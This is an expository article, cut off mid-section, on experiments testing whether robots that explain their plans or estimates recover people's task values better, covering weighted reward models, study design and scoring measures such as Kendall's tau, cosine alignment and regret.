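# Experiments on whether explanations help robots learn people's values

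## What does it mean for a robot to recover a person's values?

Robots that work with people often have to choose between conflicting goals. A robot looking for a safe way through a damaged building can hurry, look into more rooms, stop to check suspicious objects, or pick up supplies, and doing more of one usually means doing less of another. The right balance depends on what the person in charge cares about, and few people could express it in numbers before the work starts. Value learning is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence research that tries to have the machine infer this balance from what the person does or how they respond. In a small group of experiments, the robot also explains its plans or its current estimates while it learns, and the researchers measure whether it ends up closer to what the person wanted than a robot that explains nothing.

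"Values" has a narrow meaning in the experiments on explanation. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 research articles and found that definitions of "value alignment" differ widely and are often shallow. Some authors mean the broad principles that guide people's decisions, while others mean matching a machine's objective to a person's. The experiments use the second sense, and only within a single task. They teach a robot how much a saved minute is worth compared with a checked device, rather than principles such as honesty or fairness.

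### Values as weights

A value function is a list of weights that show how important each goal is relative to the others. The search robot's four goals are saving time, exploring, making safety checks and collecting resources. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used much the same four in an online game with robot scouts. For example, the person in charge might put 20% of the weight on time, 10% on exploration, 60% on safety checks and 10% on resources.

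To use these weights the robot also needs a feature for each goal, meaning a measurable aspect of its behaviour that the weight applies to, such as minutes saved or the number of suspicious objects checked. The reward of a plan is then the weighted sum of its features:

$$R(\text{plan}) = w_{\text{time}} f_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{explore}} f_{\text{explore}} + w_{\text{safety}} f_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{resources}} f_{\text{resources}}$$

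The table below shows how two routes through the building might compare, using invented feature scores between 0 and 1. The "safety-first" column uses the weights above, and the "time-first" column swaps them, putting 60% on time and 20% on safety checks.

| Plan | Time saved | Area explored | Safety checks | Resources | Reward, safety-first | Reward, time-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
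| Careful route | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The same two plans rank in opposite orders under different weights, so however much the robot plans, it cannot tell which one the person prefers without knowing that person's weights.

Only the proportions between the weights affect which plan ranks higher. Multiplying all four by ten leaves every ranking the same, so researchers fix the scale by convention. Yuan and colleagues used percentages that add up to 100. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, treated the weights as a vector of length one.

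The weighted sum is convenient, but it cannot express that a fourth safety check is worth less than the first unless somebody builds that into the feature. It also assumes that the person and the robot describe the task using the same features. If the person in charge also cares about noise, and the robot has no feature for noise, no setting of the four weights is right. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), a paper on testing whether a robot's values match a person's, explicitly assumes that both sides know the features and that the reward is linear in them.

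### From feedback to an estimate

The learner is the algorithm in the robot that infers the weights. Feedback is whatever the person gives the learner to work with, such as a demonstration, a comparison between two plans, a rating, a physical correction, or an acceptance or rejection of something the robot proposes. Inferring the reward behind observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour.

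Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner can treat many of these different kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees both options and picks one. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, though nobody lists them. Switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on.

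What a robot can learn from a person's choice depends on how the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A person is offered two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the path around it. The robot can then rule out all the weightings on which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about how much reaching the goal matters, because both paths end there.

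People also make mistakes, so a learner that took every choice as certain would sooner or later throw out the right answer. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people pick better options more often without always picking the best. For the two routes, the probability of choosing the careful one is

$$P(\text{careful}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{careful})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{careful})} + e^{\beta R(\text{direct})}}$$

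where β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, the better option wins more and more consistently.

Suppose the learner considers only the two sets of weights in the table, treats them as equally likely, and assumes β = 5. A safety-first person would choose the careful route about 89% of the time, and a time-first person about 38% of the time. If the person chooses the careful route, the probability that they are safety-first rises from 50% to about 70%, by Bayes' rule. A real learner makes the same kind of update over a continuous range of weights and over many rounds.

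The assumed β matters a great deal when the person makes a mistake. If a safety-first person absent-mindedly picks the direct route, a learner with β = 5 lowers the probability of safety-first to about 15%, which a few good answers will correct. A learner with β = 20 lowers it to roughly one in 4,000. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, in general, overestimating people's reliability harms the inferred reward more than underestimating it. The paper also provides support for the model, as it found that a noisily rational learner that fits β to the person can approximate many known systematic biases.

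The model came out of psychology and economics, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it has critics. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that people's knowledge, cognitive capacity and time limit their rationality, and that current frameworks for inverse reinforcement learning do not properly account for this. If a participant rejects a good plan because the map is confusing, better information might prevent the error, but the model treats it as noise. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on how robots should choose their questions, still describes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher as the typical assumption.

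### Three sets of weights

When a person teaches a robot, three value functions are involved: the person's true values, the robot's estimate of those values, and the person's estimate of what the robot currently values. Recovery is how close the robot's estimate is to the person's true values. Understanding of the robot is how close the person's estimate is to the robot's current estimate, whether or not the robot's estimate is accurate. The robot's estimate changes after each round of feedback, so what the person is trying to estimate changes too.

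A robot's estimate of a person's values can improve without the person understanding that estimate any better, and the reverse is also possible. A robot that learns well but reveals nothing leaves the person guessing about what it has learned. If a robot wrongly gives 60% of its weight to time and displays that figure on a screen, the person understands the robot perfectly, but its estimate is still wrong. Yuan and colleagues found both patterns in their scout game. When the robots gave no explanations, their estimates improved over the session, but the participants' estimates of the robots did not. More detailed explanations improved the participants' estimates but had no clear further benefit for the robots' estimates.

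Participants can also score well on understanding without having understood the robot, by assuming that it shares their values and reporting their own weights. Once the robot has learned those values, this answer is right. Comparing against a group that saw no explanations does not fully solve the problem, because if explanations helped the robots learn, the assumption is also correct more often in the group that saw them.

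### Why an explanation might help

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, made the basic argument that a person can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see the gaps in its understanding of the reward. The explanation shows the person what the robot has got wrong, the person gives feedback on that mistake, and the robot's estimate of the reward improves because the feedback is more informative.

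In the search example, the robot proposes the direct route as a line on a map, and the person accepts it because it looks sensible. The learner wrongly counts this as evidence that the person cares most about saving time. If the robot had also said that it currently gives most of its weight to saving time, the person could have spotted the error, rejected the plan, and kept rejecting hasty plans until the stated weights changed. They could then have turned to any other weight that was still wrong, perhaps the one on resources.

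Mirenzi and Admoni quantify the advantage of a well-informed teacher. A learner that picks its own yes-or-no question does not know the answer in advance, so on average it can gain at most one bit of information, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the right answer can choose an example that rules out more than half, but only if the teacher knows what the learner still gets wrong. In their example, several family members teach a household robot to set the table over a week. One of them returns after a few days and teaches it where the mug goes, although someone else has already done so.

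There is some evidence that people do use this kind of information. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) concluded from the studies they surveyed that feedback about the robot's learning can improve human teaching. They cite experiments by Sena and Howard in which guidance on when, where and how to give demonstrations led to more focused teaching with less mental burden.

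Any of these steps can still fail. The person may ignore the explanation, or may understand it perfectly but have only two buttons, accept and reject, to respond with. An explanation may also improve the feedback, and therefore recovery, without improving the person's understanding of the robot. A message such as "this route saves time but skips two safety checks" can help the person judge the plan correctly even if they never form a view of the robot's weights. An experiment that measures only recovery can show that explanations helped, but not whether they did so by improving the person's understanding of the robot.

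The argument draws on two bodies of research that developed separately. Reward learning goes back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked how to recover an objective from optimal behaviour in control theory. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell later brought the question into artificial intelligence as inverse reinforcement learning. Research on explanation mostly tried to make a finished system's decisions intelligible, and Yuan and colleagues complained that this changed the user's understanding of the machine but left the machine's own model the same. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a cooperative version of the inverse problem, in which a person and a robot pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, then worked out a solution in which the person acts with the robot's learning in mind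 and the robot interprets the actions accordingly. Sanneman and Shah pointed out that this requires the person to keep track of the robot's changing estimate of the reward, which may be more than people can manage, and suggested that the robot report its estimate. In 2023 Habibian and colleagues found that most work still focused on either reward learning or explanation.

### Why the test needs people

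Much of the evidence in reward learning comes from simulated users. The researcher writes a program with a true reward function and a choice rule, such as the noisily rational model, and the program answers the robot's questions. The field often calls such a program an oracle (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025). These experiments are easy to run and repeat, and they are a reasonable way to check the last step of the argument, from feedback to recovery. Results with people sometimes agree with the simulated results. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found that their method performed consistently with human and simulated teachers in a pole-balancing task. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar scores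 under the task's own reward, but the final performance gap between human and simulated ratings was small.

Neither of those comparisons involved an explanation, though, and a simulation has to make assumptions about the steps that involve the person. A simulated user misreads a sentence or gets bored only if programmers include those flaws. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), for example, tried simulated users who make random mistakes and others who give too much weight to the earlier or the later part of what they see. If the program is written so that an explanation corrects the user's understanding of the robot, the explanation will correct it every time.

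Mirenzi and Admoni tested understanding statements, in which the learner tells its teacher something it has already learned, with both simulated and human teachers. The simulated teachers took in every statement exactly, and the better type of statement recovered much of the teaching speed lost when teachers had an out-of-date view of what the learner knew. It also helped in a study with 101 people, though Mirenzi and Admoni call the effects small. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half included tests of the algorithm with anyone other than the study's own authors.

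A test with people compares explanation conditions, which are versions of the experiment that differ in what the robot tells or shows the participant about its plans, values or uncertainty. The outcome measure is the quantity researchers compare across conditions, such as recovery. In random assignment, chance decides which condition each participant gets. This spreads people who read maps easily and people who click through without thinking across the conditions, so a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the explanations had an effect.

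In a between-participants design, each person sees one condition. Yuan and colleagues used this design, with separate groups for proposals alone, brief explanations and full explanations. Nobody carries over what they learned about the robot from one condition to the next, but the study needs more people because differences between them blur the comparison. In a within-participants design, each person goes through all the conditions, so the study can compare each person's results across conditions. Mirenzi and Admoni chose this design. Because practice and fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the statements, they varied the order of the conditions to balance both the position of each one and which one came just before it.

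## Where does the correct answer come from when the values belong to a person?

To score recovery, researchers compare the robot's estimate with the person's true weights, so they first have to establish those weights. They can assign the weights and ask participants to act on them, as Yuan and colleagues did in the scout game. This gives a known answer, but participants may not adopt the assigned values. Researchers can also let participants follow their own values and measure those, as Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang did in a series of studies with students at the University of Michigan. These are values the participants actually hold, but they are hard to measure and can change while the robot is learning them.

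### Assigning the values

An experimenter can present the values as percentages, as a list of objectives in order of importance, or as a picture of the goal, such as a table laid the way the participant is supposed to want it. Only percentages specify the exact weights. Suppose a participant is told that time matters most, safety checks come next, and exploring and resources tie for last. Weights of 60% for time, 20% for safety checks and 10% for each of the others fit this order, but so do 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%. Of the two routes in the earlier table, the direct route scores higher with the first set of weights (0.60 against 0.50), and the careful route scores higher with the second (0.55 against 0.45). The experimenter therefore cannot say which route this participant ought to accept.

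A goal picture leaves even more about the person's values undetermined, because it shows the best outcome but not how bad the alternatives are. *Value Alignment Verification* gives the extreme case of a reward of zero for everything, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes all behaviours equally good. A researcher can use a goal picture to check whether the robot learned to produce the outcome shown, but not whether it learned the right weights.

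Assigning values also lets the experimenter use the same weights in every explanation condition and choose weights that differ from the robot's starting estimate, so that the robot has something to learn. The risk is that participants may forget the assigned values, ignore them or mix in their own. Suppose a participant is assigned the safety-first weights (20% on time, 60% on safety checks) but would personally put 60% on time and 20% on safety checks. If they act on the average of the two, they put 40% on each goal. A robot that infers this perfectly is still 20 percentage points off the assigned weights for both time and safety checks.

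If participants forgot their assigned weights equally often in every condition, this would mostly add noise. But explanations tend to name the goals, so a message about safety checks may remind participants that they were supposed to care about them. Recovery would then rise because the explanation refreshed their memory, even if it taught them nothing about the robot. One remedy is to keep the assigned weights on screen throughout, in every condition.

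Experimenters can use money to make participants care about the weights, which reminders do not do. Economists faced the same problem when they began to study markets in the laboratory, and Vernon Smith set out their standard solution, induced-value theory, in 1976. The experimenter promises to pay a buyer $5 for an otherwise worthless token, minus the price she negotiates for it. This gives the token a known value to her as long as she wants more money rather than less, her earnings depend on what she does in the experiment, and the money outweighs any other influence on her there, such as boredom or a wish to be fair.

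In the search task, the experimenter could pay participants $10 for each point of reward under their assigned weights. A participant with the safety-first weights would earn $7.00 if the robot took the careful route and $2.80 if it took the direct route. An impatient participant would give up $4.20 by letting the robot hurry, which may or may not be enough to deter them.

Paying participants for the plans the robot makes after the teaching is over rewards good teaching, while paying them for each judgement along the way rewards accurate judgements, and the two can conflict. A participant who realises that the robot undervalues safety might reject a good plan just to raise the robot's estimate of how much safety matters. A learner that treats every answer as a straightforward judgement would misinterpret the rejection. Showing participants a running total of their earnings is also a bad idea,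 because it tells them how well the robot is doing, which gives a crude explanation to the group that is supposed to get none.

Researchers can also check whether participants use the weights they were assigned. Asking them to repeat the percentages only tests memory, since people can recite numbers they don't use. A better check is to have them choose between a few pairs of plans with no robot involved. The researcher can estimate the weights a participant uses from these choices, then compare both these and the assigned weights with the robot's estimate. If the robot's estimate is close to the weights in use but far from the assigned ones, the fault lies with the instructions rather than the robot. Any rule for excluding participants should rely on a check made before the explanations start. If the explanations help people pass a later check, excluding those who fail it makes the groups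 no longer comparable.

### Letting participants use their own values

In the Michigan studies, a participant guided a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town, some of which contained gunmen. At each site a drone reported the chance of a threat, the robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the participant made the final decision. Sending the vehicle took about 15 seconds. Going in without it reduced health by 5 points if there was a gunman inside. The value function had only two weights, one for health and one for time, and they added up to one, so the robot had to learn a single number.

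*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the robot. The first had fixed weights and assumed that the participant shared them. The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict what the participant would do, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them. Every participant did one mission with each version, in a balanced order. Before each mission, they moved a slider to show how much health mattered relative to time.

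In one part of the study, with 30 students, the robot started from an estimate based on earlier participants from the same population. In the other, with 24 students, it started with all weights equally likely. The table gives the average results.

| Starting estimate | Robot | Average trust (0–1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Intention to rely on it (1–7) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
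| Informed | Does not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Learns, keeps its own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Learns and adapts | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Learns, keeps its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Learns and adapts | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 51.6 |

When the robot started uninformed, participants trusted the adaptive version clearly more than either of the others, followed it more often and reported less workload. When it started informed, adapting made no significant difference to trust, and participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that did not learn. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive robot seem less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in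 either part.

The students mostly cared more about health than time, so the average of earlier students was already a good guess for a new one. In any recovery study that uses personal values, a robot can score well without learning anything about the individual if participants largely agree. Researchers should report how well the population average would have scored, and preferably choose a task on which people disagree.

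The same group published two other papers on this task, but they add less independent evidence than two separate studies would. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) also found the highest trust in the adaptive robot, with 12 engineering students and an uninformed start. The group was still collecting data, so these students may be among the later 24. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) gives the same results table as the uninformed part of the larger study. The evidence from people therefore comes from roughly 54 students.

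None of this directly measures whether the robot recovered the person's values. Bhat, Shi and colleagues say that their task has no true reward function, because the person and the robot each have their own. They use the slider to calculate team performance, but don't report comparing it with the weight the robot learned. Trust is a poor substitute for that comparison. In a simulation in the 2024 paper, mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. In another case, trust was low even though the person and the robot had matching values, both being extremely cautious. The robot planned for what would work on average, while the simulated person judged the robot by what happened at each site, where caution often looked like wasted time.

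Trust also affects how much the robot can learn. The learner that Bhat, Shi and colleagues used assumes that a participant with trust $t$ simply follows the recommendation with probability $t$, and otherwise chooses according to the noisily rational model:

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1 - t)\,q$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the participant would have chosen the recommended action anyway. Suppose trust is 0.8, the robot recommends the armoured vehicle, and $q$ is 0.9 for a cautious person and 0.1 for a hasty one. The cautious person follows the advice 98% of the time and the hasty person 82%, so an acceptance barely distinguishes them. The hasty person is nine times as likely to refuse, so a refusal is much stronger evidence. If this model is right, an explanation that makes people trust the robot more could slow its learning, because they would accept more recommendations for reasons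 unrelated to their values.

### Measuring alignment without a known answer

A slider works for two goals, but Sanneman (2023) points out in *Transparent Value Alignment* that people often find it difficult or impossible to list their objectives fully and accurately in a form a machine can plan with. A researcher can instead ask the person several kinds of questions and check how well the answers fit the robot's weights, which the researcher can always look up.

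Sanneman and Shah proposed four such tests in 2021, originally to measure how well a person understands a robot's reward function. The tests can also measure alignment if participants answer according to their own values.

- In the free-response test, participants say in their own words which factors matter and which matter more. Researchers turn each answer into a set of features and pairwise comparisons, and divide the number of items it shares with the robot's set by the number of different items in the two sets together. If the person names safety, noise and "safety over noise", and the robot has safety, time and "safety over time", they share one item out of five, a score of 0.2.
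- Feature sub-selection uses the same formula, but participants choose from a list that includes features the robot does not use, and then weight the ones they choose.
- For preference elicitation, participants pick the best of several plans, and the score is the share of picks that match the robot's.
- In the best-demonstration test, participants show the behaviour they think is best. The score is the reward of that behaviour under the robot's weights, divided by the highest reward available.

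In the earlier example with two routes, a safety-first person would demonstrate the careful one. A time-first robot rates that route 0.50 and the direct route 0.60, so the person scores 0.83 (0.50/0.60) even though the person and the robot disagree about which goal matters most. This is one reason to ask about the weights as well as the behaviour.

Sanneman's thesis proposed four metrics for alignment when the person's true reward can't be accessed directly, and tested them in an experiment with people. She then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, and found two such groups. One reflects feature alignment, which is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and the other reflects policy alignment, which is how similar their choices of behaviour are. The 2021 proposal had already divided its tests along these lines, with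 free response and feature sub-selection in one group and the two tests about behaviour in the other.

A robot can choose the same plans as a person without sharing the person's values. Suppose a safety-first person has a robot that gives time and safety checks a weight of 40% each. In one building, both prefer the careful route, so the robot meets the standard in *Value Alignment Verification* there, which requires every policy that is optimal for the robot to be optimal for the person too. In another building, hurrying gains 0.5 on time and loses 0.4 on safety checks, with everything else equal, so the robot would hurry but the person would not. An experiment that checks policy alignment on only a few plans can miss this difference in values.

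*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers another measure that needs no true weights. It measures how closely a person's ranking of some behaviours agrees with the reward function's ranking of the same behaviours. The formula can also compare two reward functions, so studies with assigned values and studies with personal values could both report this measure.

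All these measures still depend on what the person says or does when asked. They do not require a true list of weights, but they cannot show whether the person would have given the same answers before meeting the robot.

### When an explanation changes the person's values

The most serious objection to using personal values is that the robot's explanations may change them. If the robot says that it puts most of its weight on health, and explains why, the participant may be persuaded. The two then agree more, and a researcher who measures the person's values at the end will record better recovery. McKinlay and colleagues note the general concern that autonomous agents may shape human values as well as act on them.

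The invented numbers below show the weight on health in two cases that look identical to a researcher who only asks at the end.

| Case | Person, before | Person, after | Robot, before | Robot, after | Robot's final error against the person's first answer | Robot's final error against the person's last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot learns | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
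| Person changes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A change in a participant's values can distort other measures too. Bhat, Shi and colleagues scored team performance by weighting the remaining health and time by the participant's own slider setting, so the score can rise even if the mission goes no better. A mission that ends with 80% of health and 20% of the time left scores 62 if the participant put 0.7 on health, and 74 if they put 0.9.

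Bhat and colleagues (2024) argue that their robot adapted to people rather than the other way round. Performance was similar with all three robots, which they take to mean that participants made much the same decisions each time and only the adaptive robot learned to match them. That is plausible, but individual scores varied widely, so the averages could hide fairly large changes in behaviour. A more direct test would be to check whether participants, who set the slider again before the second and third missions, moved it towards the weights of the robot they had just worked with. The published results do not include this analysis.

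There is some evidence that robots can change people's answers in a task about values. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) had 17 students and researchers choose which of two words better described a set of images representing a human value. By design, both words fitted each set about equally well. Two robots then gave their answers, and the participant could change theirs. Participants switched in 22.73% of trials when both robots disagreed with them, and in under 3% when only one did.

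One robot talked about images in terms of human experience, to seem aware of values, while the other described only how they looked. Most participants could tell the robots apart, but the one that seemed aware of values was no better at changing their answers. This result gives little reason to think that people defer to a robot because it appears to understand values. The pressure to change answers came from two robots agreeing, which may matter more in a game with several scouts than in one with a single robot.

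The result does not easily apply to weights. Choosing a word for a picture matters less than deciding how much safety is worth, and the robots gave answers without arguing for them. The 22.73% is about 15 switches in 66 trials. A few easily swayed participants could have produced many of those switches, but the statistical test treated trials as independent. The experimenters also did not ask again later, so the participants may have gone along with the robots without changing their minds.

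To distinguish the robot learning participants' values from the robot influencing them, an experiment on explanations could measure those values before and after the session by having participants choose between plans, without showing the robot their choices. The group without explanations should answer both times too, because people's answers drift as they get to know a task. Answering beforehand may also make people stick to their first weighting for consistency. Leaving out the first measurement for a random half of each group would show how much this matters.

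Measuring participants' values before and after the experiment shows whether they changed, but not whether the robot caused the change. To test that, the experimenter can randomly assign participants to robots that start with a heavy weight on either safety or time. If participants' values end up closer to those of the robot they were assigned, the robot influenced them. If this effect is stronger with explanations than without, the explanations added to it. Testing participants again a week later, with no robot present, would show whether the change lasted.

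However, a person's later answer may be the better one, because someone who has never led a search may only find out what they care about by doing it. People can also change their choices because they learned a fact, such as that most buildings contain explosives, while caring about safety as much as before. Giving everyone the relevant facts at the start reduces this problem. Researchers should also decide in advance whether to score the robot against the earlier or the later values, and report both.

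Researchers can also check for this by running the same explanation conditions with assigned values. If an explanation shifts participants from their assigned weights towards the robot's mistaken ones, measured recovery gets worse, because the correct answer doesn't change. With personal values measured at the end, the same influence makes recovery look better. If recovery improves only with personal values, researchers should therefore suspect that the explanations changed participants' values.

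## How is a recovered value function scored?

Once researchers have a person's true weights, they can score the robot's estimate by comparing the order of the goals, comparing the weights themselves, or working out how much the person loses when the robot acts on its estimate. The same robot can do very well on one score and badly on another. The examples below use one person, who puts 70% of the weight on safety checks, 15% on time, 10% on exploration and 5% on resources.

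### The order of the goals

Yuan and colleagues scored their robot scouts with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that depends only on the order of the goals. Four goals make six pairs: safety and time, safety and exploration, safety and resources, time and exploration, time and resources, and exploration and resources. If the robot puts $C$ of these pairs in the same order as the person and $D$ in the opposite order, then

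$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

A robot with the whole order right scores 1, and one with the order exactly backwards scores −1. Reversing a pair takes one from $C$ and adds one to $D$, which lowers the score by 2/6, or 1/3. A robot whose only mistake is swapping safety and time scores 0.67.

If no goals are tied, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. Yuan and colleagues reported an average $\tau$ of 0.2 with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, which correspond to 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With six pairs, the three groups averaged 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 in the right order, so the largest gap between them is about one pair.

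Because τ depends only on the order of the weights, swapping safety and time lowers the score as much as swapping exploration and resources, although the person cares far more about the first mistake. A robot whose weights have moved only slightly from an even split, to 25.3%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.7%, gets a perfect score if they are in the right order.

Ties complicate the score, and they occurred in the scout game, where two of the seven assigned value functions had two equally important goals. The simplest version, τ-a, keeps dividing by all six pairs and gives a tied pair no credit either way. The other common version, τ-b, reduces the divisor to allow for the ties:

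$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(6 - t_{\text{person}})(6 - t_{\text{robot}})}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of tied pairs in each set of weights. A learner that works with decimals almost never produces an exact tie, so if the person's weights contain a tie, the robot cannot reach 1 on either version. The table shows the best score it can get.

| Person's weights | Tied pairs | Best possible τ-a | Best possible τ-b |
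|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 10, 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

When there are ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ for τ-a is the share of pairs ordered correctly, with each tied pair counted as half right, but it can't be read this way for τ-b. Yuan and colleagues do not specify in their main text which version they used, so the percentages above are exact only if there were no ties.

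The scouts also started with 25% on every goal, so all six pairs were tied. This start scores 0 on τ-a and is undefined on τ-b, where the formula divides zero by zero. If the software breaks ties by the goals' order in a list, the starting score could fall anywhere from −1 to 1, depending on the weights assigned to the participant. Any measure of improvement since the start of the game would then depend partly on that order. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by assigning weights without ties and deciding beforehand how to score the uniform start.

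### The weights themselves

To take the size of the weights into account, researchers often treat each set of weights as an arrow and measure the angle between the two arrows. The score is the cosine of that angle, which robotics papers usually call alignment:

$$\cos(\hat{w}, w^*) = \frac{\hat{w} \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert \, \lVert w^* \rVert}$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the person's true weights, $w^*$, and the robot's estimate, $\hat{w}$. The two weights for each goal are multiplied together, and the sum of these products is divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths to remove the effect of scale. A score of 1 means the estimated weights are in exactly the right proportions.

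Cosine scores are easy to misread when all the weights are positive, because the cosine then cannot fall below zero. A robot that has learned nothing and still has 25% on every goal scores 0.69 against the example person. A robot with the person's weights in reverse order, 5% on safety and 70% on resources, scores 0.19. A cosine of 0.8 may therefore be only a modest improvement over the starting estimate, so studies should report the starting estimate's score as well.

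The cosine compares the true weights with a single estimate, but many learners hold a whole range of possible weights, each with a probability. Mirenzi and Admoni averaged the alignment over that range. With every set of weights scaled to length one, their score is

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{belief}}\,[\,w \cdot w^*\,]$$

Suppose a learner is split evenly between two candidate weight vectors, each 60 degrees from the true weights but on opposite sides. Their average points in the same direction as the true weights, so its cosine is 1. But each candidate has a cosine of 0.5, so the expected alignment is 0.5. The learner gets a high expected alignment only if it puts most of its probability on candidates close to the true weights.

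Mirenzi and Admoni chose this score because one well-aimed comparison can make the learner's average estimate perfect while the learner is still very unsure. Their table-setting task had nine weights, which could be negative. If a learner in that task began with every direction equally likely, and one perfectly aimed comparison ruled out half of them, the cosine between its average estimate and the true weights would be 1, but the expected alignment would be about 0.27.

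However, expected alignment does not separate uncertainty from error. A learner that is certain of an answer 60 degrees from the truth scores 0.5, the same as the undecided learner. If explanations lead people to give more consistent feedback, the score can rise only because the learner becomes surer of an estimate that was already good. Reporting the cosine of the average as well would show whether the estimate itself improved.

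### What the robot's mistakes cost

Regret is the true reward lost when the robot acts on the learned values instead of the true ones. If $p^*$ is the best plan under the person's weights, $\hat{p}$ is the plan the robot picks, and $R^*$ is the reward under the person's weights, then

$$\text{Regret} = R^*(p^*) - R^*(\hat{p})$$

Suppose the robot can choose between a thorough search and a fast sweep, with these invented feature scores.

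| Plan | Safety checks | Time saved | Area explored | Resources | Reward for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough search | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Fast sweep | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Robot A ranks the goals in the right order but gives them almost equal weight. Robot B correctly gives safety far more weight than the other three goals but ranks those three in reverse order.

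| Robot | Safety | Time | Exploration | Resources | τ | Cosine | Plan chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% | 1 | 0.77 | Fast sweep | 0.34 |
| B | 60% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 0 | 0.94 | Thorough search | 0 |

The person misses out on nearly half of the available reward with Robot A, even though its ranking is perfect, while Robot B behaves perfectly despite a τ of zero.

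The cosine is the better measure here, but it often fails too. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) considers a mobile robot that trades path length against jerky movement. The true weights were 0.5 and 0.5, and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), had the same cosine of 0.98 with the true weights. On one trip, the first estimate had a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. On a trip to a different goal, the first had a regret of 0.17 and the second had none.

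They also tested random pairs of true and estimated weights on three planning problems: a moving robot, a simulated car and an arm serving drinks. The average correlation between the cosine and the reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. They drew the estimates at random instead of running a learner, so this does not show how well the two scores agree for the fairly good estimates a working learner would produce. Still, it suggests that a high cosine does not guarantee good behaviour.

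Wilde and Alonso-Mora also proved that for any cosine below 1, the regret can be arbitrarily large. In a task like the search, however, regret is limited because every feature lies between 0 and 1. The robot picks a worse plan only because its weights are wrong, so its regret cannot exceed the sum of the errors in those weights. For Robot A, the errors add up to 0.80 and the regret is 0.34.

Raw regret is hard to compare across tasks because it depends on the units. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which multiplying every reward by ten turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10 without changing the best behaviour. One remedy is to divide the plan's reward by the best available reward, as in the best-demonstration test. For Robot A this gives 0.36/0.70, or 0.51. But adding one point to every plan's reward raises the ratio to 0.80, even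 though it doesn't change which plans are better.

Normalised reward avoids this by measuring where the robot's plan falls between the worst plan and the best:

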